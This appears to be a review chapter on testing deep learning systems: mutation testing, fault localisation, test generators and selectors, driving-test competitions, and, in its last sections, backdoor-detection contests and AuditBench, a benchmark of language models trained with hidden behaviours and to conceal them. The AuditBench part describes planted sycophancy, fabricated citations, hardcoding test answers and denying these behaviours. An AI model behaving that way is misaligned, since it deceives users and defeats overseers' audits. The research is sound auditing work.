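Coupling is high if the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Similarity also requires the reverse. Here is an invented example with four inputs:

| Input | M(t) | F(t) | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
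| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The coupling is 1.4/2.0, or 0.70, and the similarity is 1.4/3.0, or 0.47.

DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64. Ahmed's team counted ties in DeepCrime's favour, but its lead was also statistically significant in tests that don't depend on how ties are counted. Inserting faults before training therefore seems to produce more realistic mutants.

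Even DeepCrime's mutants match real faults only loosely. Most of its operators had a median coupling of 0.5 to 0.6, and their median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Coupling can also be high simply because the real fault is severe. If a faulty network gets everything wrong, its coupling with every mutant is 1. Similarity was low partly because the study compared each fault with mutants of all kinds. A network with the wrong loss function won't necessarily fail on the same images as one with missing data. Comparing each fault only with mutants of the same type would show how well DeepCrime imitates that mistake.

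The real faults are also questionable. The study took 25 of them from DeepFD, and only two bugs in that collection met all four of the audit's conditions for realism. Several programs were too easy to be informative. In three of them, which shared an artificial dataset, nearly all the mutants reached perfect accuracy, so there were few failures to compare.

Another 19 faults were errors in datasets, such as duplicates and missing values. Both tools imitated these less closely than they did programming mistakes, and similarity stayed below 0.4.

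### The cost of retraining

DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault across Ahmed's 86 faults. With five runs per mutant, a typical fault required 765 training runs, and some programs took days. Ahmed and colleagues cite one study in which altering trained networks was about 150 times faster than inserting faults before training. In another study, the newer tool MuFF, which also alters trained networks, generated mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

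Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025), in *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, save time at a different step, the testing of the mutants. Their tool runs each mutant on a small sample of inputs, groups mutants with similar outputs, and fully tests one from each group. This cut testing time by 28% on average and changed the mutation score by only 0.72%. They tried it on mutants made by altering networks that were already trained. It could also be used with DeepCrime, but every mutant would have to be trained first.

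Researchers can avoid some of the training by sharing mutants. The DeepCrime team published its MNIST mutants as *DeepCrime mutations for MNIST* (2021), the first part of which is 38.9 GB. Researchers are also still developing ways to alter trained networks, such as *TensorMutation* (2026), which uses machine learning to generate changes to the weights.

### Ranking fault localisation tools on real and inserted faults

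A fault localisation tool is meant to find the faulty part of a program. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, compared four such tools on nine real faults and 13 DeepCrime mutants. Besides DeepFD, they tested DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT, which apply fixed rules while the network trains, and Neuralint, which checks the program against 23 rules without training the network.

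Each tool's score combines recall (the share of actual faults it finds) with precision (the share of its answers that are right), and gives recall more weight. At first, the team accepted only the documented fault as correct. But different changes may repair the same network, so they also searched for other fixes that worked at least as well. They found an average of 69 per mutant and 28 per real fault, and scored the tools again, counting these as correct too.

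| Tool | Mutants, documented fault | Real faults, documented fault | Mutants, other fixes included | Real faults, other fixes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| UMLAUT | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

When only the documented faults count as correct answers, DeepFD is third on the mutants and far ahead on the real faults. When the other fixes also count, it leads on both. Accepting more answers is reasonable, but it favours a tool that reports many faults at once. DeepFD can detect only five types of fault and often reports three or four of them together.

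DeepFD also had an advantage on the real faults, because all nine come from its own collection, and its developers chose the five fault types partly because they were common in that collection. The later audit cites two of the nine, including the program trained on rows of ones and zeros, as examples of unrealistic bugs.

Each mutant also has only one fault, while the real programs have 2.7 on average. With only nine real programs, a single success can change the ranking. UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis each found a documented fault in only one program, the same one for both. The study is a good reason not to assume that a ranking on mutants will hold for real faults, but it can't show how often the two rankings differ.

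Three of the tools did worse on the real faults than on the mutants, but mutants aren't always easier. Jahangirova and colleagues mention an earlier study by Kim and others in which repair tools did better on real faults. The mutants in that study came from larger networks trained on more data.

### Can mutants stand in for real faults?

Panichella and Liem argue that mutation testing doesn't carry over neatly to machine learning. In ordinary software, a mutation tool changes the program and leaves the tests alone. Panichella and Liem compare training to a programmer revising a program until it passes a set of tests. In this comparison, the training algorithm is the programmer, the trained network is the program, and the training data is the set of tests. A tool that changes the training labels therefore changes the tests. Altering a trained network does change the program, but often in ways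 that no training algorithm would, such as duplicating a layer.

They also question both hypotheses behind the method. A competent programmer's code is supposed to be close to correct, but nobody can say exactly what a correct network is, and a perfect score on the training data is usually a bad sign. It is also unclear what counts as a simple fault, since a small change in training can affect every weight. Some of the most important mistakes, such as collecting biased data, aren't small changes.

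The objection about labels matters less when mutants serve as test subjects. Testing whether a tool can find mislabelled data requires a network trained on mislabelled data, whether we call the labels "program" or "tests". DeepCrime's operators imitate mistakes that people have made, which partly addresses the objection about realism, but they may reproduce the code of a mistake without its effects.

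Evidence on those effects is mixed. *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (2023) trained a fault finder on DeepCrime mutants and reports a correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults. Results from Ahmed's team also support some coupling, but the low similarity makes a mutant a poor substitute for any particular real bug. Their weaker results on data errors fit Panichella and Liem's point that small changes don't capture many data problems.

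Jahangirova and colleagues recommend using mutants alongside real bugs. Mutants can cover rare types of fault and larger networks, both of which collections of real bugs mostly lack. The person who inserts a fault also knows exactly what it is. Real bugs are still needed to check whether a tool that finds inserted faults can also find accidental ones.

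## Test generators and test selectors compared on ordinary image datasets

A test input generator makes new inputs to try to expose wrong behaviour. A test selection method picks the few inputs in a large unlabelled pool that a person should label and check first. Neither has a standard benchmark, so researchers usually compare them by counting failures on familiar datasets such as MNIST. These comparisons usually lack known faults, which a tool like DeepCrime could supply.

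### How DeepHunter makes test images

DeepHunter is a fuzzer of the kind described in section 1. It takes an image that the model classifies correctly, changes it within limits meant to keep the content recognisable, and records a failure if the model no longer gives the original label. If the label stays the same but the new image increases coverage, DeepHunter queues the image for further changes.

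The simplest measure is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold for at least one test input. The idea comes from ordinary software, where tests can't reveal a bug in a line of code they never run.

DeepFault, another generator, finds neurons that are unusually active when the model makes mistakes and alters images to activate them more strongly. AdvGAN trains a second network to produce changes that make the model misclassify images, so each new image takes only one pass through that network. SinVAD uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. SinVAD changes these numbers to generate a new image.

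### Four generators on three datasets

In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues ran these four tools on three trained models: LeNet-5 for MNIST, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet. They repeated each experiment ten times, using a different set of 100 images that the model had classified correctly each time.

The comparison used two measures of success. The defect detection rate is the share of original images from which a tool makes at least one image that fools the model. The attack success rate is the share of all generated images that fool it. Suppose a tool makes ten variants of each of 100 images, and 380 of the 1,000 variants fool the model. If those 380 come from 71 originals, the detection rate is 71% and the attack success rate is 38%.

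| Generator | Detection rate, MNIST | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, ImageNet | Seconds per image, MNIST | Seconds per image, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 72.0% | 34.0% | 2.15 | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 90.0% | 42.6% | 0.18 | 743 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 15.6 | 60 |
| SinVAD | 89.0% | 52.3% | 100% | 57.6 | 540 |

The ranking is different on every dataset. AdvGAN is first on MNIST and last on ImageNet, while DeepFault goes from last on MNIST to first on CIFAR-10. SinVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is meaningless because its autoencoder couldn't handle large, detailed pictures and produced invalid images, some of them black. If SinVAD is excluded, DeepFault is first on ImageNet too.

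On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found a failure for 72% of the original images, but only 6% of the images it generated fooled the model. That 6% rate is a problem for anyone who has to check every generated image by hand, though it may not matter to someone who wants at least one failure per original.

Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that DeepFault's strategy doesn't suit simple images like MNIST digits. Its changes may also have been too small. On MNIST, DeepFault altered images by 0.13 on average, compared with 3.83 for AdvGAN and 9.41 for SinVAD, and a tool that barely changes an image will rarely fool the model. The study ran all the tools with their default settings and, unlike RobustBench, set no common perturbation budget, so a high detection rate may only mean that a tool was free to make larger changes.

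The study also measured naturalness with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person, so lower scores are better. DeepHunter had the worst score on MNIST (0.45) and the best on CIFAR-10 (0.23) and ImageNet (0.22). Mzoughi and colleagues report that tools with higher success rates tended to make less natural images, but AdvGAN had both the highest success rate and the most natural images on MNIST.

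The measure of diversity is less convincing. It is the standard deviation of the size of the changes, so a tool that added the same fog to every picture at different strengths would score as diverse.

The ten repetitions make it unlikely that a lucky choice of images decided the ranking, but they don't show whether it would hold for another model, because each dataset was tested with only one. The MNIST network was also tiny and the ImageNet one large, so AdvGAN could have done worse because of the dataset or because of the network's size.

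### Failures that aren't failures

SinVAD's black pictures are an extreme case of the problem, described in section 1, that an altered image may no longer match its original label.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the model chooses from. A picture of a car is invalid for a model that recognises animals, though the model will still name an animal. They tested five generators on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet. DeepJanus ran only on MNIST because it redraws digits as adjustable curves. For each dataset it ran on, a generator produced images that fooled the model: 100 each for MNIST and SVHN, starting from the digit 5, and 20 for ImageNet, starting from a pizza.

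They recruited 220 people online, had two of them label each image, and excluded images on which the two disagreed about validity. In the table, "valid" is the share of the remaining images that people could label, and "label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
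|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SinVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Most of the images were valid, but many no longer matched their original labels. SinVAD generated 100 images of house numbers that apparently fooled the model. The two assessors agreed that 67 were valid, and at most about six of those still showed a 5. If a generator turns a 5 into a 1 and the model answers "1", the model is right, but a raw count of failures still includes that image.

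SinVAD's detection rate on MNIST was 89% in the 2025 study, but Riccio and Tonella had earlier found that only 58% of its valid MNIST images kept their label. Many of those detections were therefore probably false, though we can't multiply the two percentages because the studies used different versions of LeNet. SinVAD did better on ImageNet in the earlier study because Riccio and Tonella replaced its autoencoder with BigGAN, a stronger image generator. Its score therefore depends heavily on the generator, which users can swap.

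Checking every image by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Both use an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and reject images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. Overall, their verdicts matched human judgments 78% of the time. One validator rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people had accepted, apparently because the backgrounds weren't completely black. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including the SinVAD pictures that people couldn't recognise. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed, which was the more common problem in this study.

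The ImageNet figures come from only 20 images per tool and one kind of object. Even so, the digit results are a good reason for anyone comparing generators to have people label at least a sample of the failures.

### How a selection method chooses

Selection methods reduce labelling by choosing from existing inputs, either real or prepared by someone else. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unlabelled scans and a doctor has time to check 100. If the model is wrong on 3% of the scans, a random sample of 100 will contain about three mistakes, and a good selection method should find more.

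DeepGini picks the inputs about which the model is least certain. If the model gives the possible labels probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the score is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

An image with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a DeepGini score of about 0.04. One with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores about 0.66, so DeepGini would send the second image to a person first. The score takes very little computation, but it can't find mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

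Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) compares the signals an input produces inside the network with those the training data produced. It finds the nearest training example with the predicted label, then divides the input's distance to that example by the example's distance to the nearest one with any other label. Distances of 3 and 2 give a score of 1.5, which means the input is far from any training example that would support the prediction, while distances of 1 and 4 give a score of 0.25. DSA selects the inputs with the highest scores.

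### Fifteen selection methods and three purposes

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 methods, including random selection, on how well each finds faults, estimates the model's overall accuracy from a small sample, and chooses data for retraining.

They used MNIST digits, film reviews from IMDb, Android apps that may be malware, and road images from which a model predicts a steering angle. They combined these with 13 models to make 30 settings. In 17 of them, the test data differed from the training data in one of five ways:

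- someone had corrupted the inputs, for example with blur;
- someone had turned them into adversarial examples;
- they came from a later year;
- they came from a different source;
- the mix of labels had changed.

Each method selected 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, an average of 125. The table gives averages over the 22 classification settings. The last two rows are calculated from the study's detailed results.

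| Method | Failures among 125 inputs | Clusters of failures | Error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105.1 | 10.2 | 73.1 points |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 6.9 | 35.9 points |
| Random selection | 15.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 points |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 2.2 | 13.8 points |

DSA was in the best statistical group for failures in 21 of the 22 settings, and it ranked first at every selection size. The kind of shift made little difference to the rankings. But DSA took more than ten times as long as DeepGini on average.

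The method best at finding failures is the worst at estimating accuracy, because 84% of the inputs it picks are failures. Random selection gave the best estimates for these 22 settings, ahead of four methods that their inventors had tested for estimating accuracy. DeepEST, one of the four, was off by 22.7 points. This comparison may be unfair to DeepEST, which is designed to find failures, so its selections have to be suitably weighted before they can be used to estimate overall accuracy. In the first MNIST setting, 30% of DeepEST's selections were failures, compared with 5% of the whole test set. This 25-point difference is almost exactly the error that Zhang and colleagues report, which suggests that they left the weights out.

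No method was clearly best for retraining. Across all 30 settings, the best method raised accuracy by an average of 4.46 points, compared with 4.04 for random selection. The ranking also changed with the number of inputs. STD, a method that chooses a varied set, ranked last with 50 inputs and first with 200.

### Many failures, few clusters

Zhang's team also estimated the number of faults by grouping similar failures into clusters, as described in section 1. DSA's advantage is smaller on this measure. It found almost seven times as many failures as random selection but fewer than four times as many clusters, and it was in the best group for clusters in only 12 of the 22 settings.

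The film reviews are the clearest example. These are the results for a simple linear model on the original IMDb test set:

| Method | Failures among 125 reviews | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 123.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepGini | 68.5 | 2.0 |
| DAT | 34.5 | 7.5 |
| Random selection | 21.3 | 4.0 |

Almost every input DSA selected was a failure, but nearly all the failures looked alike. Random selection found twice as many clusters of similar failures with about a sixth as many failures. DAT, which combines uncertain inputs with randomly chosen unusual ones, found the most clusters. Larger selections didn't help DSA. When the team selected between 500 and 1,000 reviews for another IMDb model, DSA found 610 failures in 2.7 clusters on average, and DAT found 193 in 16.7. DAT is the better choice here for a developer who wants to find as many different weaknesses as possible, even though it would rank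 far behind by number of failures.

To check that clusters correspond to faults, Zhang and colleagues retrained models on most of one cluster at a time and tested them on the rest of it and on other clusters. Accuracy rose by 67 to 87 points on the same cluster, depending on the dataset, and by 16 to 32 points on the others. This large difference is good evidence that clusters are closer to faults than single failures are. It doesn't establish their conclusion that each cluster represents a unique fault, because fixing one cluster also partly fixed the others, and they tried only three clusters per dataset.

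The published cluster counts also contain errors. One average is −0.75 clusters, several methods have more clusters than failures in one Android setting, and two IMDb settings have identical cluster counts for all 15 methods despite different failure counts. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, though the gap between DSA and DAT on film reviews appears in several settings.

Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study which found that existing test generators also tend to produce redundant failures from a limited range of changes. The researchers proposed reporting which kinds of change make the model fail, instead of listing every image that does.

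### Does neuron coverage track fault finding?

For classifiers, the evidence on coverage-guided testing is mostly negative. In Zhang's study, choosing inputs to maximise neuron coverage found fewer failures than choosing them at random. Guo and colleagues list 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing. The earliest, from 2019, found no significant link between neuron-based coverage and error rates on natural inputs. It attributed the good results of high-coverage tests to how the tools generated them, which resembled an adversarial attack.

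Test set size can also mislead, because a larger set usually covers more neurons and contains more failures. Another study therefore kept the number of tests fixed and varied the share of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage, which is based on measures like DSA, rose with the number of errors. Neuron coverage didn't, but it rose with the number of classes in the test set, so it seems to measure variety to some extent.

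Inserted faults provide a stricter check. In *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025), Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues made 129 mutants of three image classifiers. The correlation with the mutation score was only 0.25 for surprise coverage, but 0.87 for their own measure, the average distance between test inputs and the centre of their class inside the network. This result is promising, but it comes from the researchers who invented the measure.

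The steering models are an exception. Neuron coverage found the most failures there, 66 among 125 images, compared with about 38 for random selection. DSA and DeepGini couldn't be used because they need a model that chooses among labels.

Coverage matters less for generators than its role in their design suggests. *FuzzInsight*, by Vekariya and colleagues, guided the same fuzzer with seven coverage measures and found only modest differences in the coverage reached and in how much retraining on the resulting images helped. Running times ranged from about two hours on average for the fastest measure to more than two days for the slowest, a finer version of neuron coverage.

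### Competitions for testing self-driving cars

Researchers have organised competitions for some kinds of testing tool. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes one on selecting tests for simulated self-driving cars. Each test is a road, and simulating it takes a long time, so a tool should pick the roads on which the car is likely to fail.

The organisers used 32,580 tests in 36 suites and knew which ones failed because all of them had already been run. Each tool could learn from 80% of a suite and then had to select from the other 20%. Entrants wrote their tools to a common interface, and the organisers ran all five tools and a random selector on the same machine.

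| Tool | Tests selected per suite | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 67.8 | 80% |
| DRVN Tool | 14.0 | 74% |
| Graph Selector | 72.3 | 54% |
| CertiFail | 47.7 | 52% |
| DETOUR | 68.4 | 47% |
| Random selection | 88.2 | 38% |

ITS4SDC also needed 58% less simulation time per failure than random selection. The share of selected tests that failed is an incomplete score, because a tool could get 100% by choosing a single obvious failure. DRVN Tool scored almost as high as ITS4SDC by this measure, but it found only about 10 failures per suite, compared with about 55 for ITS4SDC. The competition didn't score tools on how many of the available failures they found.

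The competition provided a common interface and a random baseline, and its organisers ran every tool under the same conditions. A borrowed image dataset comes with labels but none of these. The organisers also withheld the benchmark from entrants, which makes it harder to tune a tool to the test. This protection was imperfect because they took the tests from SensoDat, a dataset they had presented in 2024.

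The competition doesn't solve the problem of counting faults, because Birchler and colleagues count every failing test as a fault. They also measured how varied the selected roads were and found no clear difference between tools. An earlier contest for tools that generate roads, the *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023), evaluated how varied the failures were, which is closer to what a developer needs.

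In the 2026 competitions, tools had to order tests so that failures come early. *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026) describes an entry that ranks roads by their chance of failure, predicted from their curves, angles and lengths. Entrants could choose between two conferences, and according to the *Competition Overview*, the organisers ranked each conference's entrants separately.

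Competitions have also begun to cover language models. In the *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), four tools tested assistants, including an industrial one, that answer drivers' questions from a car's manual. ATLAS had the highest average score, Exida had the best failure rate, and CRISP found the most failures.

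## AuditBench: language models with planted behaviours

AuditBench is a set of 56 language models with unwanted behaviours that its makers planted through training. Researchers use it to compare auditing tools, which are techniques for finding a trained model's unwanted behaviours. These tools are hard to score on an ordinary general-purpose model because nobody has a full list of its unwanted behaviours to check the results against.

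Some behaviours appear only with certain users or topics, and testers can't try every possible prompt. For example, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose weights anyone can download, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Their own test prompts didn't reveal this, and they needed a large automated search to find prompts that did. Suppose an auditing tool reports that such a model favours one country in political discussions. Without a list of the model's actual behaviours, we can't tell whether this is a discovery or a false alarm. If the tool reports nothing, we can't tell whether it missed something.

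Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *AuditBench* by planting the behaviours themselves, much as DeepCrime inserts faults into conventional models. They therefore know at least one thing wrong with each model and can check whether an auditor finds it.

### Earlier contests with planted backdoors

Organisers of backdoor-detection contests had already used planted behaviour as ground truth. A backdoor, or trojan, makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input, such as a small patch on a picture. In TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, the test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and ran detectors on hidden test sets. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, write that false alarms persisted, partly because clean models can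 learn shortcuts that look like trojans, and that detectors tended to overfit to the models of a single round. In 2022, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues organised *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, with more than 6,000 networks and a separate track for making trojans that are hard to detect. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) states that in the final round organisers tested detectors on networks trained with the winning evasive method. In the 2023 contest, which used language models, entrants knew the harmful output and had to recover the trigger. One entrant's best run, reported in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), found inputs that produced the output 98.7% of the time, but it scored 0.167 for matching the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random sentences. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that recovering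 the real trigger was much harder than finding some input that works.

### The 56 models

The main AuditBench models are all versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and they play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, a model with the behaviour called Contextual Optimism gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Other behaviours include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code.

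Sheshadri's team planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcripts.** The model trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. It then tends to behave as the documents describe when told that it is PRISM-4.

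Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked about themselves. According to the *AuditBench* announcement on LessWrong, document-trained models did so on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. To make the audits harder, the team gave every model further training, either weaker or stronger, that made it much less likely to admit the behaviour. The 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, give 56 models.

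To check that the planting had worked, the team put each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and had a language model score the replies. All 56 models showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama model. A second set, based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, takes less compute to run, and several later studies use it.

### How an audit works

The auditor is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, running as an agent. It can chat with the target model, change the target's standing instructions and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. The agent is told that the target has a planted behaviour but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it has to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the guesses with the true description, and the run succeeds if any guess captures the behaviour.

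The agent audits each model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, including one with chat alone. This makes 896 runs per set-up and 11,648 in total.

People can't repeat an audit in this way, because they know the answer afterwards. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate a single model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, so they could hardly investigate the same model again with a different tool.

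The tools fall into three groups. Black-box tools change how the agent questions the target:

- With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply and the target continues from there.
- With user sampling, the target writes the next message as if it were the user.
- With text completion, the target continues a piece of plain text outside any chat.
- Petri, an existing auditing agent, runs its own test conversations with the target beforehand, and the investigator can read summaries of the 50 that Petri's judge rated most concerning or bizarre.

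White-box tools use the target's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations to push the replies towards a trait such as honesty. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into features with readable labels. The logit lens shows which words the model would be most likely to produce if its calculation stopped partway through. Activation oracles are language models that describe the activations in plain language.

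The third group consists of prefilling, user sampling and text completion with help from a second language model. This helper writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the target, and returns the results to the investigator.

### Which tools helped

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
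| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a helper model, and without the helper they do no better than chat alone. Part of their advantage may come from the number of prompts. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens excludes what the tools return, so one call can return 100 replies, whereas an agent with chat alone has to write every message itself. Comparing these tools with a helper that writes 100 ordinary chat messages would show how much the special ways of prompting add, but none of the 13 set-ups includes such a helper.

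The small differences near the top don't mean much either. Each figure comes from 896 runs but only 14 behaviours, so a different selection of behaviours could easily reverse the order of the tools that scored 53.2% and 51.6%.

Chat alone is enough for behaviours that appear in most replies, such as flattery. An extra tool helps more when the behaviour depends on the user or topic. In one example, the agent audited a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with activation oracles.

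### Results depend on how the behaviour was planted

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the stronger kind. On the second group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and none of the tools raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

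Text completion with a helper model ranked first almost entirely because of its results on the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with weaker concealment training and 82.6% on those with stronger. Each of the four groups contains 14 models, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. The gap probably arises because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will often produce something similar when asked to continue a document. Companies don't normally train a model on 40,000 reports of its hidden faults, so this tool may be much less useful on real models.

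White-box tools also did best on the easiest models. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones. One reader of the announcement found this surprising, because the concealment training targeted only the models' responses, and took it as bad news for white-box auditing. Another replied that the results are stronger evidence against the current tools than against the whole approach. That seems the fairer reading, since the test included only five such tools.

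Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 models, all with the weaker concealment training, and included those models in the published results. This may have contributed to the pattern, and a fairer test would leave those 12 models out.

To address the problem of training methods, the team used four combinations and reported results for each. They advise others to do the same, since nobody knows which combination most resembles a future model with a real problem. The overall ranking is still an average over these four, and adding more document-trained models would make text completion look even better.

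### Why useful evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri's team also tested each tool without the investigator agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, a difference the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that the agent doesn't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

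A tool can also distract the agent. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about serious sabotage, which has little to do with the 14 behaviours. After reading the summaries, the agent questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri did help with some behaviours, such as a tendency to agree with mistaken users, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But the agent found the animal welfare behaviour, in which the model withholds information that might help someone hurt animals, in only 37 runs, down from 60.

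Honesty steering was worse because steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

Sometimes the agent has the right evidence and draws the wrong conclusion. One behaviour makes the model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent interpreted it as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On the model that cheats at programming problems, sparse autoencoders found features related to the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. It's easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to work out an unknown one from the same evidence, so a tool's score without the agent can be too optimistic.

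The ranking applies to Claude Haiku 4.5 with this budget. A newer, more capable model might use the same tools better, which could change the ranking.

### Ten guesses and a language model as judge

Ten guesses are generous, because the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong ones. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten. The agent also knows there is something to find, and all 56 models have a planted behaviour. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and agreeing with mistaken users, are well-known problems that an auditor might include in a list of ten without much evidence. TrojAI included clean models, so its organisers could measure false alarms, but AuditBench's success rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model.

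Sheshadri and colleagues deal with part of this by requiring the judge to reject vague guesses, so "gives inconsistent feedback" shouldn't count for the model that praises only Anthropic researchers. The same rules apply to every tool, which makes the comparison between tools more reliable than the success rates.

The judge may still make mistakes, particularly when a guess is partly right, though its task is fairly easy because it is given the true description. The team publishes the judge's full instructions. Human checks of a sample of its verdicts would show how often it is wrong and whether its mistakes favour any tool.

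Even a perfect judge can only score guesses against the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that Llama had other behaviours before they trained it, so an agent might correctly report one of those and get no credit.

The team had also planted a behaviour by accident. When they scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for other odd behaviour, they found that some models continued past the end of a reply and wrote the user's next message. This appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was a mistake in the data for that training, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In a test on the worst model, the rate fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%, and the remaining cases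 were false positives. The percentages above come from the repeated experiments, so they differ slightly from those in the original announcement, where chat alone scored about 37%.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones?

Training a model intensively on one behaviour may leave traces that make the behaviour unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues list this among their limitations, and later work suggests it matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it with white-box tools. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of tests on these models, but in only 16.3% on models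 that had learned it by imitating another model's replies. Mixing the behaviour into the model's original training data, a more realistic method, also tended to make it harder to find.

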